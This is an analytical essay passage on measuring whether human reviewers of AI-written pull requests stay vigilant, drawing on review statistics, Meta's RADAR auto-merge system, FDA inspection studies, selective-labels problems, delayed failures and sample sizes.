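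The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

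The recorded outcomes barely changed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked how often a merged pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Authors did this 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others. But they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often. Defects wouldn't cause that, so the authors were probably busier. The remaining difference was less than one point and could easily be due to chance. The result was similar over two weeks.

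These figures fit warranted trust fairly well. Reviewers may have saved their comments for changes that needed them, while better models and AI reviewers kept defects down. Reviewers also don't seem to have given AI-written work less scrutiny than other work. AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and were about as likely to get a human review.

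The figures are also consistent with reviewers becoming less vigilant, if the extra defects haven't yet caused visible trouble. People revert a change only after they notice a problem, and they may fix the problem in a later change instead. He and colleagues warn that reverts and follow-up fixes are short-term proxies that miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also note that the changes the company labels as AI may tend to be safer ones. They conclude that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some harm.

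The test of follow-up fixes is weak for two further reasons. First, authors opened a bug fix within a week of nearly half of all pull requests, so the measure mostly records ordinary work. Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a doubling of escaped defects from 0.85 to 1.7 percent. Second, the test compares AI-written changes with other changes from the same month. If reviewers had become laxer about both kinds, both would fail more often and the difference between them could stay at zero.

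Even accurate outcome data would reflect the whole review process, not just the people in it. If the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, the human reviewers could have stopped reading the changes without affecting how many were reverted.

### Comparing work that got more and less review

Meta lets some code changes merge with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RADAR, that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents a fiftieth as often.

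RADAR chooses changes that look safe, partly by using a model that predicts which ones will cause incidents. These changes should therefore fail less often than the rest, even if human review would have prevented some of their failures. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a causal estimate. Meta could get one by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the two halves.

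Selection can also make review look harmful. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked fixes to agents' merged pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Within the same project and after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is presumably because difficult changes attract more comments and also fail more often, not because reviewers' comments cause bugs.

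### Inspections that stopped predicting recalls

The clearest precedent for an outcome test comes from medical device factories. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah analysed 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over seven years, along with 2,863 product recalls.

When an investigator visited a plant for the first time, a good inspection result predicted a 31 percent lower risk of a recall than a bad one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). By the same investigator's second visit, the result no longer predicted recalls. Whatever the inspection found, the recall rate was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third.

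The abstract of *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* confirms the 21 and 57 percent figures, but says only that results become unreliable as an investigator gains experience with a plant. Regressions in the paper's appendix suggest that reliability declines gradually. If they measure experience relative to its average, as the coefficients imply, a clean result was associated with a recall hazard about 31 percent lower on a first visit, 19 percent lower on a second and 5 percent lower on a third. There were 3,197 first visits but only 1,285 second and 171 third visits, so a weaker link on later visits could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The small number of third visits also makes the 57 percent figure less certain.

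The FDA didn't assign investigators at random, which could have distorted the results if riskier plants kept the same investigator for longer. But plants with more recent recalls or worse previous inspections did not have more repeat visits. Plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest kind of approval did have more, and the analysis adjusted for this.

#### Why prediction is a better test than counting violations

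Ball said in an Indiana University press release that a count of violations doesn't accurately show whether a plant is getting better or worse. Jin and Lee faced this problem with restaurants, where a falling count could mean a cleaner kitchen or a less careful inspector. Similarly, a rising approval rate could mean that the AI's work has improved or that its reviewers have become less careful.

How well reviewers' confidence predicts failure depends much less on the overall quality of the work. Suppose reviewers mark each approval as confident or doubtful, and 1 percent of January's confident approvals and 5 percent of its doubtful ones later fail. If the agent then halves its defects and reviewers stay as careful, the rates might fall to 0.5 and 2.5 percent, and doubtful approvals would still fail five times as often. If reviewers stop reading and mark approvals out of habit, the two rates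 will converge, however good the agent has become.

A loss of predictive power doesn't prove that the inspector stopped looking. In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen suggests that growing familiarity may let the plant relax its standards. A plant might also tidy up only what it expects a particular inspector to check.

In the appendix, the recall hazard rose by about 22 percent with each consecutive visit by the same investigator, but it was lower when an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant. An investigator who returns after a gap may look more carefully, or the colleague may already have made the plant fix its problems.

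An inspection can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises prediction methods that treat outcomes as independent of earlier human decisions. If a bad result prompts a plant to repair everything, that plant may have no more recalls than one with a clean result, and a very good inspector's results would seem not to predict recalls at all. This could explain the difference between first and later visits only if plants responded more thoroughly to an investigator they already knew.

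### Rejected work has no outcome

Plants usually keep operating after a bad inspection, so Ball, Siemsen and Shah could see what happened after both good and bad results. But a rejected pull request never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have failed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial.

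Because of the missing outcomes, an overseer can't see the benefits of approving more work. In the earlier example, when the agent's defect rate fell to 10 percent, the maintainer was right to raise their threshold and approve 92 percent of its work instead of 83 percent. The defective share of those approvals would rise from 2.4 to about 4.5 percent. The outcome record would show the failure rate nearly doubling but not the sound changes that the maintainer used to reject by mistake, so a correct decision to approve more would look like a loss of vigilance.

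De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. One such correction gives extra weight to approved items that resemble the rejected ones. It can't work for changes to the login system if reviewers always reject them, because there are no approved changes of that kind to weight.

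Differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions this approach in its discussion of patients whose treatment determines whether doctors see them recover. Suppose an organisation randomly assigns work to two equally skilled reviewers. Out of every hundred items, the stricter reviewer approves 80, of which 2.5 turn out to be defective, and the more lenient one approves 90, of which 4 turn out to be defective.

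If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, plus ten more items, those ten contain 1.5 defects and 8.5 sound changes. If an escaped defect does 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the extra approvals do as much harm as 2.25 wrong rejections but prevent 8.5, so they are justified. If a defect does ten times as much harm, the extra approvals do as much harm as 15 wrong rejections and are not justified. The calculation fails if the reviewers differ in skill, because the lenient one may then reject some sound work that the strict one would approve.

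The organisation can also ask experts to judge what would have happened if rejected work had been approved. The study of patients uses expert judgments for cases without an observed outcome, but treats those judgments as imperfect guesses. For code, experts would grade a sample of rejected pull requests.

### Recent approvals have had less time to fail

If 4 percent of the changes approved each month have a defect, and half of the remaining hidden defects surface every 90 days, then by the end of July about 3.1 percent of January's approvals will have visibly failed, but only 0.4 percent of July's. A manager who compared the two months would think quality had improved sharply, when July's defects had simply had less time to surface.

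The solution is to count only failures that occur within a fixed time after approval. With a 30-day limit, the failure rate would be about 0.8 percent for both months, although the manager would have to wait until the end of August for July's result. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a 30-day limit for their main failure rates and excluded pull requests they couldn't follow for that long, which left 4,505 of the agents' 6,774 merged pull requests.

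The study counted fixes for only 30 days. Half of those it found arrived within the first week, but the result can't show how many defects take longer than a month to surface. A short limit is especially risky if reviewers still catch obvious bugs but have started to miss subtle ones. Obvious bugs would cause trouble quickly, but the subtle ones getting through might not appear for a year, so the 30-day failure rate would stay flat.

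### Failures that nobody finds or counts correctly

A defect enters the record only if someone notices it and traces it to the approved change. Suppose 2 percent of items in January are approved with a defect and people eventually find half of these defects, so the recorded rate is 1 percent. If the true rate doubles to 4 percent by July but people find only a quarter of the defects, the recorded rate is still 1 percent. Reading less code could cause both changes, because people would miss more defects during review and come across fewer old ones later.

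Some problems never lead to a revert or a bug report. Few developers would revert a working change because it ran slightly slower, for example. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) links AI-generated code at Google to a 5 to 8 percent increase in the use of computing resources. The increase was detectable because Google monitors the resources that individual functions use.

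Crude measures can also include unrelated bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9 percent of agents' merged pull requests were followed within 30 days by a bug fix to at least one of the same files. People and a language model then checked whether each fix corrected the original change, which left only 4.5 percent. If the confirmed cases doubled to 9 percent and the unrelated ones stayed constant, the crude measure would rise only from 22.9 to 27.4 percent.

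They also found that agents' merged work had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix as human-written work in the same projects (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The GitHub study of 400 reviewers drew on the same dataset, and by June 2025 those reviewers were approving agents' work at a higher rate than people's. The greater odds of a fix suggest that the higher approval rate was not fully warranted.

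But the number of fixes also depends on how easy fixing is. In 69.6 percent of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, the agent that wrote the original change also opened the fix. A developer who can get a small fault fixed by writing one sentence may ask for fixes that nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines to see how soon after merging someone modified them. They ran 22 cross-project analyses of code by the agent Devin. Fifteen showed that Devin's code was modified sooner than human-written code when every line was treated as independent evidence, but only 3 did when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together, which is no more than chance would produce.

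The independence assumption matters because one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines. Similarly, if a faulty library breaks twenty approved pull requests, an organisation has learned about one mistake, not twenty. It should decide how to count failures, and for how long, before it compares one period with another. Rahman and colleagues also found that simple keyword rules agreed poorly with people about why a change was made, so searching for the word "fix" is an unreliable way to identify defects. Language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

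### How many approvals the test needs

Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures requires a large sample. Suppose an organisation wants to detect a doubling of escaped defects from 0.85 to 1.7 percent of reviewed items, by the same statistical standard as for seeded defects. The number of reviewed items it needs depends on how many of the defects surface. The last column assumes a hundred maintainers who each review three pull requests a week.

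| Escaped defects that surface | Items needed per period | Time per period |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,700 | 9 weeks |
| Half | 5,500 | 18 weeks |
| One in five | 13,800 | 46 weeks |

The company with the doubling target averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect 13,800 in two months, but it lacks a reliable record of which changes were defective. A small team may know the history of every bug but approve too few changes to detect a trend.

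Lijo also recommends blind audits of finished work, which avoid the wait for defects to surface. A perfect audit would need the 2,700 items in the first row, which would take 1,350 hours per period at half an hour each.

Outcomes are least useful as evidence when failures are rare and serious. In the earlier example of a harmful command that takes a forty-hour week to undo, reading permission prompts is worthwhile if more than 1 command in 14,400 is harmful. A developer would need to see about 43,000 commands in a row without harm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that threshold. At a hundred prompts a day, that would take about 430 working days.
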